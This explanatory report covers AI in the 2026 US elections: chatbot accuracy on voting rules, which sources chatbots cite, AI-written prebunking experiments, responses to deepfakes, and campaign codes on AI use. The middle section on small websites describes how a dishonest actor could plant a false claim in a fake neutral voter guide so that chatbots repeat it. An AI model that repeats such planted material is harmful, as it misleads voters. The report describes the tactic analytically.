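A language model learns from text that its developer collected months before an election. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) point out in *Inside AI's election news diet* that the model therefore has to get current information about a race from web pages that it searches for, skims and selects. If it picks an old page, it can give a deadline from the last election as if it were current.

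ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) explains that voting rules differ between states and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next. This makes chatbot errors more likely. For example, a chatbot can find a correct page about mail ballots and still give a voter the wrong answer because the page describes a different county.

Linking to official election websites is the usual remedy. When a county moves a polling place, its staff know first and can update the page the same day, so a voter who follows the link gets the right address even if the chatbot's summary is out of date. In early 2024, Anthropic showed Claude users who asked about elections a pop-up that sent them to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voting information site. The company acknowledged that its model wasn't trained often enough to provide real-time information about specific elections, according to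 Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*.

Chatbots often leave out links to official election websites. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* reports two rounds of tests on ChatGPT and Google's AI, covering 497 answers from six states in autumn 2025 and 402 from Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania in early 2026. In the second round, one of the Google accounts had a history of browsing sites sceptical of elections. The tools had improved, but they sent people to their state's official election website less than half the time (States United Democracy Center, 2026). Nobody seems to have measured how many voters follow the links when they do appear, so the case for including them is based more on common sense than on evidence.

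### How candidates can influence the answers

Campaign websites made up only 4.6% of all citations in the seven-product test, compared with 17% for local and regional news and 10.8% for national news. The chatbots cited about ten sources per answer, so if links to campaign sites were spread evenly, roughly one answer in two would include one.

In answers about an attack on a candidate, local news rose to 31% of citations, while reference sites such as Wikipedia and Ballotpedia fell from 18% to 4%. A candidate who answers the local paper's questions about an accusation is therefore more likely to affect a chatbot's answer than one who posts a rebuttal on Instagram. In October the chatbots cited social media much less, and they cited campaign sites about two and a half times as often as all social platforms combined.

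It makes sense for a campaign to keep a plain, dated page of the candidate's positions and to correct errors on the reference sites that chatbots consult. Vote Smart, a nonprofit that keeps records on politicians, launched a chatbot called Civic Sage in April 2026. According to BriefGlance's *Can AI Be Nonpartisan?* (2026), Civic Sage uses voting records, public statements and candidates' replies to a Vote Smart questionnaire. A candidate who fills in the questionnaire therefore supplies some of the information it uses. These steps cost little, but no trial has shown that they change what voters read.

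A small website can have far more influence on chatbots' answers about an election than a campaign can. Ben Torres Ezrick used AI agents to compile profiles of thousands of candidates for his site, the Ballot Brief, and hoped that chatbots would read it. *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026) reports that in tests by The Washington Post, ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of answers about the election and Copilot in 75%. ChatGPT often relied on three such sites, all tiny and almost entirely dependent on AI to gather and summarise their data.

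The Post's figures don't show that the Ballot Brief is inaccurate or biased. But if one honest person can reach so many voters, a dishonest one could try to do the same. ISD's earlier research showed that people can influence chatbots by publishing material on subjects with little reliable information, which researchers call data voids. One example is a state legislative race with no newspaper coverage. An opponent could publish what looks like a neutral voter guide, include a false claim about a vote, and wait for a chatbot to repeat it without disclosing the source's motives. A Senate candidate with hundreds of news stories is much harder to misrepresent this way.

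### Warnings about rumours, by article and by chatbot

AI can also help to correct false claims. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), from Caltech and two other universities, tested AI-written warnings during the 2024 election. The warnings explained why a claim was false before people came across it, a method called prebunking. The researchers surveyed 5,432 registered voters between October 24 and November 4, and 4,385 of them again between November 11 and 15.

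The researchers randomly assigned people to one of two subjects, non-citizens voting or errors on the voter rolls. Some got a warning about rumours on that subject, while the control group got AI-written material on a neutral topic such as making a plan to vote. About nine in ten people in each group talked with a chatbot and the rest read an article. Everyone then read two short published articles that made the false claims, such as one about thousands of dead people on New Mexico's rolls, and rated their agreement with the claims from 0 to 10.

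| Outcome, on a scale from 0 to 10 | Effect straight after the warning | Effect after the election |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the rumours people were warned about | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Belief in rumours on the other subject | −0.48 | −0.44 |
| Confidence in the national vote count | +0.16 | +0.08, too small to distinguish from zero |

The warnings reduced belief in the rumours slightly. In the control group, reading the false articles raised belief by about 0.19, while among people who had been warned it fell by 0.13, a difference of about a third of a point. Average belief before the warnings was 4.7. Republicans averaged about 7 and Democrats about 2.5, so the effect was small next to the gap between the parties. The warnings also affected belief in rumours about the other subject, which suggests that people learned something general about such claims.

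The gain in trust had mostly disappeared by the second survey. Donald Trump had won by then, and Republicans' confidence in the count had risen by about a point relative to other voters', which outweighed the warnings' effect of 0.16. The warnings also didn't significantly change people's confidence that officials would count their own ballot or their county's ballots correctly, probably because the rumours concerned distant states.

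Plain articles reduced belief in the rumours about as much as the chatbot did, probably because both contained the same facts. The chatbot took its arguments from the articles, added background from the federal cybersecurity agency, and followed a script, so the main difference was that people could ask it questions. That may matter little to someone who only needs to learn why a particular claim is false. The chatbot's estimated effect on trust in elections was larger, but only 624 people read an article, compared with 4,808 who talked with the chatbot, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference either way. An article is the obvious choice for a county office with no software budget, and staff can check every sentence before publishing it, which they can't do with a chatbot.

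### What voters could turn to in 2026

Election offices' websites were the most reliable source on how to vote. Officials were cautious about chatbots, though ABC News' *Should you ask AI about voting?* (2026) found that some officials saw an opportunity in them. Officials also had to answer false claims about their work. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center said that misinformation, some of it related to AI, had exposed more officials to threats of violence. Los Angeles County's registrar publicly warned about AI-altered footage of ballot counting, and Maryland's new law requires its top election administrator to correct false voting information when there are credible reports of it.

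Election offices have few resources to spare for this work. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that researchers presenting days before the midterms called for better coordination between officials, AI companies and civil society, and for more money and expertise for these offices.

Some nonprofits tried to improve the chatbots themselves. *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* (2026) describes how Democracy Works, which runs TurboVote, wants to supply AI tools with reliable answers to practical questions about registration, ID and ballot deadlines. VoteMate, a nonpartisan assistant, uses Democracy Works' data alongside a voter's actual ballot. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes plans to test whether VoteMate gives people the knowledge they need to decide, and to compare its accuracy and neutrality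 with those of the leading chatbots. There are no results yet.

*A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) tested a similar tool, a chatbot that answered questions about the 2024 election from nonpartisan sources, with 2,474 eligible voters from California and Texas. Those who used it rated its information as trustworthy and unbiased, and reported stronger intentions to vote and warmer feelings towards the other party's supporters. People often say they will vote and then don't, so the result doesn't show that turnout rose. Users' trust also doesn't show that the chatbot's answers were correct.

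Newsrooms and fact-checkers mostly helped after suspicious material had appeared, as The Texas Tribune, PolitiFact and OPB did with the Hunt video, the Talarico ads and the Brim-Edwards photo. Their reporting can establish what happened, but its effect on voters is less certain. In experiments, fact-checks undid the benefit of a false denial but did not undo the damage from the Pelosi and Buma deepfakes.

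### The first hours after a fake

Suppose a candidate for the state legislature learns on the last Friday before an election that a realistic video shows her confessing to a bribe. Her staff should immediately save the video, its web address, the name of the account that posted it and any notice of who paid for it, because the person behind it may delete it.

Her options depend on where the video is running. If an outside group bought television time, her lawyer can press the station to reject the ad, but that won't work if her opponent's campaign bought it. On YouTube, she can ask for the video's removal, and she will find copies faster if she has already signed up for likeness detection. Many state laws also let her ask a judge for an order, but few courts can act over a weekend. Official investigations take even longer, as the cases of Jonathan Lockwood and Steve Kramer showed.

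A candidate's own reply is the quickest and best-supported remedy for a deepfake of her. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment, telling viewers that a specific video was a deepfake removed more than half of its effect. Viewers read that notice before watching the video, so she should first try to reach people who haven't seen it, by texting supporters and calling local reporters. She should identify the specific fake, since general warnings about deepfakes also make people doubt genuine recordings.

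The denial should also say what she was actually doing, if she can prove it. Spearing and colleagues suspect that a gap in the story keeps people believing a false claim, though they didn't test whether filling the gap helps. When a fake distorts a real speech, the campaign can post the full recording next to it, which takes minutes if someone has kept the original. For James Talarico's remark about the border, restoring the missing half of the sentence, about the lock on the door, corrects the distortion.

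Answering a fake publicly can spread it further. If only a few hundred people have seen it, reporting it to the platform and warning reporters privately may be wiser than holding a press conference. No experiment has established how widely a fake must spread before a public response is the better choice, so a campaign will usually have to guess from the view count. Once the story is public, a local newspaper's report on the fake helps more than the candidate's own post, partly because voters who ask a chatbot about the confession will probably get answers drawn from local news.

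## Codes of conduct for campaigns

A candidate can undo only part of the damage from a convincing fake, so several groups have tried to persuade campaigns not to make fakes. Their codes and pledges can cover political speech that the First Amendment prevents states from banning, but they bind only the people who accept them.

### The consultants' code

The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) has the most detailed code. Its board, half Republican and half Democratic, voted unanimously in spring 2023 to condemn deepfakes in political campaigns, and the AAPC (2023) published the policy that May. It covers realistic computer-generated video, pictures and audio that are based on a person's face or voice and intended "to lead voters to deceptive conclusions" about a candidate, party or issue. Labeling the material as fake does not exempt it. The ban also covers uses other than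 advertising, and deepfake ads can't win the association's awards. The AAPC also urged media companies and platforms to refuse such ads, though local stations can't legally refuse a candidate's ads.

This is stricter than the law in most states that regulate election deepfakes, where a label is enough. But the definition depends on the maker's intent, so the Republican Senate committee could cite the AI notice on its fake of James Talarico in its defence, as it could under Texas law. The rule about notices doesn't fully prevent this, because it applies only to material that already meets the definition. The AAPC also promises to support members who make satire, provided the images and quotes they use are accurate.

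The 2023 policy interprets the AAPC's general code of ten promises, which members must sign every year. The association had more than 2,100 members by late 2025. They promise to avoid false or misleading attacks, to document any criticism of an opponent "accurately and fully", and not to support anyone who uses practices the code forbids. These promises apply to fake footage and also to misquotation, which deepfake laws mostly miss. If an AAPC member made the ad about Talarico's welcome mat, leaving out the lock on the door would arguably break the code even without AI.

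### How the association enforces it

Under the AAPC complaint rules, anyone can file a complaint with the ethics committee, but only against an active member. They must file within 180 days of when they learned, or should have learned, of the conduct, and must name the promise that the member broke. The committee doesn't normally ask for more evidence, since the association doesn't see itself as an investigator. It can reprimand members, take back awards, and suspend or expel people for serious or repeated violations, but none of these penalties takes an ad off the air.

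Anyone who saw the Senate committee's Talarico video on March 11, 2026 had until about September 7 to complain. The deadline for ads from October falls in April 2027, so complaints about the last weeks of the campaign may still come.

The AAPC doesn't seem to have announced any discipline over a deepfake. It could have disciplined someone without announcing it, because the process is confidential and it decides what to publish. In February 2024 the AAPC (2024) condemned the fake Biden robocall, provided the reported facts were true, but it didn't name Steve Kramer, say whether he was a member or mention a penalty.

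The award ban hasn't stopped consultants from entering deepfakes. The AAPC advertises its Pollie Awards as the only political awards held to its code of ethics. In the association's March 2026 survey, a Democratic consultant who had judged that year's entries reported seeing several that used AI to make "falsified video content of opposing candidates". It is unclear from the comment whether any of them won.

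Julie Sweet, director of advocacy at the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), told NOTUS (*Deepfakes Are Everywhere, and Many Campaigns Aren't Prepared*) that people bound by the association's code label their AI content, while bad actors don't. That may be true of many members, but she offered no figures. Under AAPC's policy, a label doesn't excuse a deceptive deepfake, so a consultant could follow a state's labeling law and still break the code. AAPC's *First-Ever Deepfake Compliance Guide for Political Campaigns* (2025) covers disclosure, consent and legal risk, and gives members a state-by-state chart of penalties.

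### What parties and candidates promised

On May 16, 2023, Public Citizen (2023) wrote to the Democratic and Republican national committees, asking each to promise not to deceive voters with deepfakes, pledge that its affiliated candidates wouldn't either, urge independent groups to do the same, and call for a law against the practice. At a minimum, it wanted every deepfake to carry a prominent watermark. The group argued that the technology favours neither party, so everyone has an equal interest in preventing its abuse.

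Neither committee seems to have made the pledge. The Democratic National Committee has rules on which chatbots its staff may use, but these aren't a promise to voters. In October 2025 the Republican Senate committee released an AI-generated video of Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, saying "every day gets better for us" about the government shutdown. Schumer had said this to Punchbowl News, but no footage of it existed. The video had a small AI tag in the corner, and a spokesperson defended it by saying that AI "is here and not going anywhere", according to WBUR's *Inside the current and future use of AI in political ads* (2025).

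Campaigns can also write their own policies. In the May 2026 survey of 68 campaign professionals, 32% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans had a formal AI policy, according to Anchor Change's *The partisan divide in campaign AI use*. About half of the Republicans had no policy at all, compared with a fifth of the Democrats. The percentages suggest a sample of about 28 Democrats and 31 Republicans, so roughly nine Democrats and three Republicans had formal policies. A formal policy may cover only passwords and voter data.

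In 2023 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, asked the presidential candidates to take an "AI Pledge". According to Nover in GZERO Media, candidates who took it would promise to label any communication made with generative AI, and not to use AI to misrepresent what they or a competitor had said or done, or to confuse people about how to vote.

Days after Mike Collins released a deepfake of Jon Ossoff in November 2025, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked Ossoff's campaign to commit to not deceiving voters with deepfakes that invented or misattributed an opponent's words or actions. The campaign agreed, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2026). There don't seem to be any reports that it broke the commitment.

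In March 2026 a spokesman for Stacy Garrity, the Republican candidate for governor of Pennsylvania, told Spotlight PA (2026) that her campaign's policy was not to produce anything that misled viewers into believing something was real when it wasn't. He was defending a picture that mocked Governor Josh Shapiro's supposed presidential ambitions, and he called the picture parody and "clearly not a real photo". Shapiro's spokesman did not say whether the governor's campaign had a policy.

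In October Garrity released an ad in which an AI-generated Shapiro talked about taxes, abortion and data centres. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) quotes the fake Shapiro announcing that AI had made the ad, then saying he had fast-tracked data centres right after receiving $5 million in political contributions. Shapiro's campaign called the ad dishonest. A viewer who knows the voice is artificial could still believe that Shapiro had admitted to trading favours for money. Garrity's campaign could reply that the ad misled nobody because it disclosed the use of AI, and her policy was only about whether the footage was real.

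### Guidance for advertisers and for targets

In *The AI Election Ad Surge* (2026), an opinion article for the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections, Divya Sridhar recommends the Digital Advertising Alliance's transparency principles for political ads as a common baseline across the states. The principles call for a clear sponsor, an accessible notice, records of where material came from and someone to hold accountable. A purple icon on an ad can link to verified details of the sponsor. BBB National Programs, a nonprofit that runs industry self-regulation schemes, monitors compliance and can refer cases to government agencies. The principles help voters find out who paid for an ad, but a sponsor that identifies itself could still invent an opponent's words.

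Other advice is for candidates who might become targets of deepfakes. Matt Hodges of DigiDems, which places technology staff with Democratic campaigns, told NOTUS that candidates should post often in their own voice so that voters learn how they sound. He also recommended building contacts at social media companies in advance and setting up a way to send voters authentic recordings quickly. In 2025 NOTUS spoke to more than a dozen members of Congress from both parties, and none had an emergency plan for election deepfakes.

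### Why the parties' norms diverged in 2026

Republican sponsors accounted for 88% of the tracked spending on AI ads by mid-October 2026, according to Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026). Republicans also used AI against each other, including in a Kentucky congressional primary, where one ad showed Representative Thomas Massie holding hands with two left-wing Democrats and checking into a hotel with them, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections*.

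Democrats mostly avoided using AI to fake their opponents, but they still used it in other ways. An ad for Harry Dunn, a Democratic congressional candidate in Maryland, briefly showed AI-generated men in suits marked "Crypto" and "AIPAC" throwing golden basketballs at a carnival. The scene fits the norm most Democrats followed, since it shows no real person and nobody would think it had happened.

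Republicans can make a good case for cheap, obvious fakes. Political ads have always used actors, impressionists and cartoons, and a Republican consultant wrote in the AAPC survey that AI dramatisations are "ethically no different than actors". In New York, Bruce Blakeman's campaign for governor ran an ad in which the Tooth Fairy runs out of money because of the cost of living under Kathy Hochul. Viewers would not mistake this for news footage, and the ad makes an ordinary political argument that opponents can answer. A rule against it would protect nobody and would favour candidates who can afford a costume and a film crew.

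The case is much weaker for realistic scenes. Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, mocked Ossoff's reported spending on hair and makeup with AI ads that showed him having beauty treatments and carried no AI notice. A senator might well have had these treatments, so viewers had less reason to suspect a fake. In Kentucky, the Democratic candidate Zach Dembo said he had expected opponents to lie about his record, but not about his appearance.

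The Democrats' best argument is that realistic fakes harm both parties. Recordings are useful evidence only while people generally trust them, and every convincing fake weakens that trust a little. A candidate who makes one may later need voters to believe a genuine video. Ossoff called the ads about him a slippery slope toward "the destruction of truth in political debate". Labeling a fake doesn't prevent this harm, because viewers still learn that a lifelike face may be artificial.

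Democrats also had practical reasons for restraint. In Anchor Change's survey, 61% of Democratic professionals were very or somewhat concerned that voters would react badly to AI, compared with 52% of Republicans, though both the gap and the sample were small. Democrats were also the main targets of deepfakes, so condemning them was in their interest. They have not yet had to keep their commitment in a race they thought a deepfake would win for them.

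### One candidate and six uses of AI

The table shows how four codes would apply to six uses of AI that a candidate for the state legislature is considering, if her consultant belonged to the AAPC and she adopted the other three promises as her own.

| Use | AAPC code | Fowler's AI Pledge | Ossoff's commitment | Garrity's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An email drafted with AI | No rule on AI text | Needs a label | No rule | Allowed |
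| Her speech, translated, in a clone of her voice | Allowed unless meant to deceive | Needs a label | No rule | Allowed if listeners know the voice is AI |
| A chatbot that texts voters | No rule on AI text | Needs a label | No rule | Probably allowed unless it poses as a person |
| An illustrated attack ad | Allowed if its claims are accurate | Needs a label and accurate claims | Allowed | Allowed |
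| A realistic video of her opponent reading real quotes | Probably banned, even with a label | Probably banned | Probably banned | Banned unless viewers can tell it is fake |
| A realistic video of her opponent saying invented words | Banned, even with a label | Banned, even with a label | Banned if it misleads voters | Banned unless viewers can tell it is fake |

Only Fowler's pledge affects the email, and it would require a label on almost everything her staff write with a chatbot. Labels make people trust an ad somewhat less, so disclosing help that deceives nobody would put her at a disadvantage.

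The cloned voice might mislead voters into thinking she speaks the language. An opening sentence explaining that AI translated her speech would satisfy all four codes. The Republican Senate committee also labeled its fake of Talarico, but he had not agreed to it, whereas she is having her own words translated and has agreed to the use of her voice. None of the four codes mentions consent, although consent separates these two cases better than a label does.

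Chatbots are the largest gap in these codes. The deepfake policy of the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) covers pictures, video and sound, but not a bot that writes in a candidate's style. The company Akillion sells trained bots to campaigns. But the AAPC's general promise to avoid misleading attacks would still apply to anything a bot wrote about the candidate's opponent, so a consultant could have to answer for sentences that no one on the campaign had read.

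Consultants disagree most about showing an opponent reading real quotes. The AAPC survey covered a similar case, a realistic recording of a candidate reading a quote that had appeared only in print. With a disclosure, 48% of members called it ethical and 40% unethical; without one, the figures were 14% and 76%. A year earlier, before the Schumer video, 42% had called the disclosed version ethical and 46% unethical, but with samples of about 200, the change could be due to chance.

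Many members therefore accept something that their own code probably forbids. They could argue that an accurate quote doesn't mislead voters, but the staging can mislead even when the words are real, as with the Talarico video. The candidate can avoid the dispute by showing the quotes as on-screen text, with a date and source, while a narrator reads them. All four codes allow that, and it costs almost nothing.

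The codes come closest to agreeing about fakes that attribute to people words they never said. But Garrity's policy leaves room for such a fake if it is disclosed as fake, as her ad about Shapiro was, while the AAPC's and Fowler's codes rule it out even with disclosure.

### When a rival ignores the rule

If a deepfake shifts the margin between two candidates by one point, each candidate is a point better off using one, whatever the other does. If both use one, the margin ends up where it started, but voters have seen two fakes. Both candidates would prefer a race without any. Public Citizen was right that the parties share an interest in restraint, but that doesn't give either candidate a reason to be the first to hold back. A Democratic consultant in the AAPC survey feared that without real penalties, the side "most ruthless in making stuff up" would have an unfair advantage.

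Deception is a bad strategy only if it hurts a campaign more than it helps. In 2024 most campaigns expected voters to punish deepfakes, so they held back without signing a code of conduct. That restraint weakened after the White House and the Republican Senate campaign committee posted fakes and suffered no obvious penalty. Experiments suggest the penalty was smaller than campaigns feared, at least for a party as a whole.

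A candidate's promise also doesn't bind outside groups. Even if Collins had made the same promise as Ossoff, Senate Leadership Fund could still have spent without limit on fakes of Ossoff. A candidate can publicly ask a friendly group to stop, as Public Citizen wanted the parties to do, but the group can refuse, and the candidate still benefits from its ads.

The promises most likely to last are narrow and easy to check. Ossoff's campaign could keep its promise and still use AI for emails, research and translation. Any journalist who saw a deepfake of Collins would have known the campaign had broken that promise. Fowler's pledge asked candidates to label every AI-assisted message, which few could do consistently and nobody outside a campaign could verify.

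It also helps if a candidate gains something by keeping the promise. When Talarico labelled an ad "Made by humans, not AI", he turned restraint into an argument about Ken Paxton's honesty. Using a deepfake after that would have undermined the argument and could also have lost him voters who disliked the fake. This tactic works best against a rival who is already using AI, so it gives candidates much less reason to hold back when neither side has started.

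Two opponents could also make a joint promise that releases each of them if the other breaks it, so neither has to fear being the only one to hold back. No pair of candidates seems to have done this in 2026, and any pair that did would still have needed some way to deal with the super PACs.
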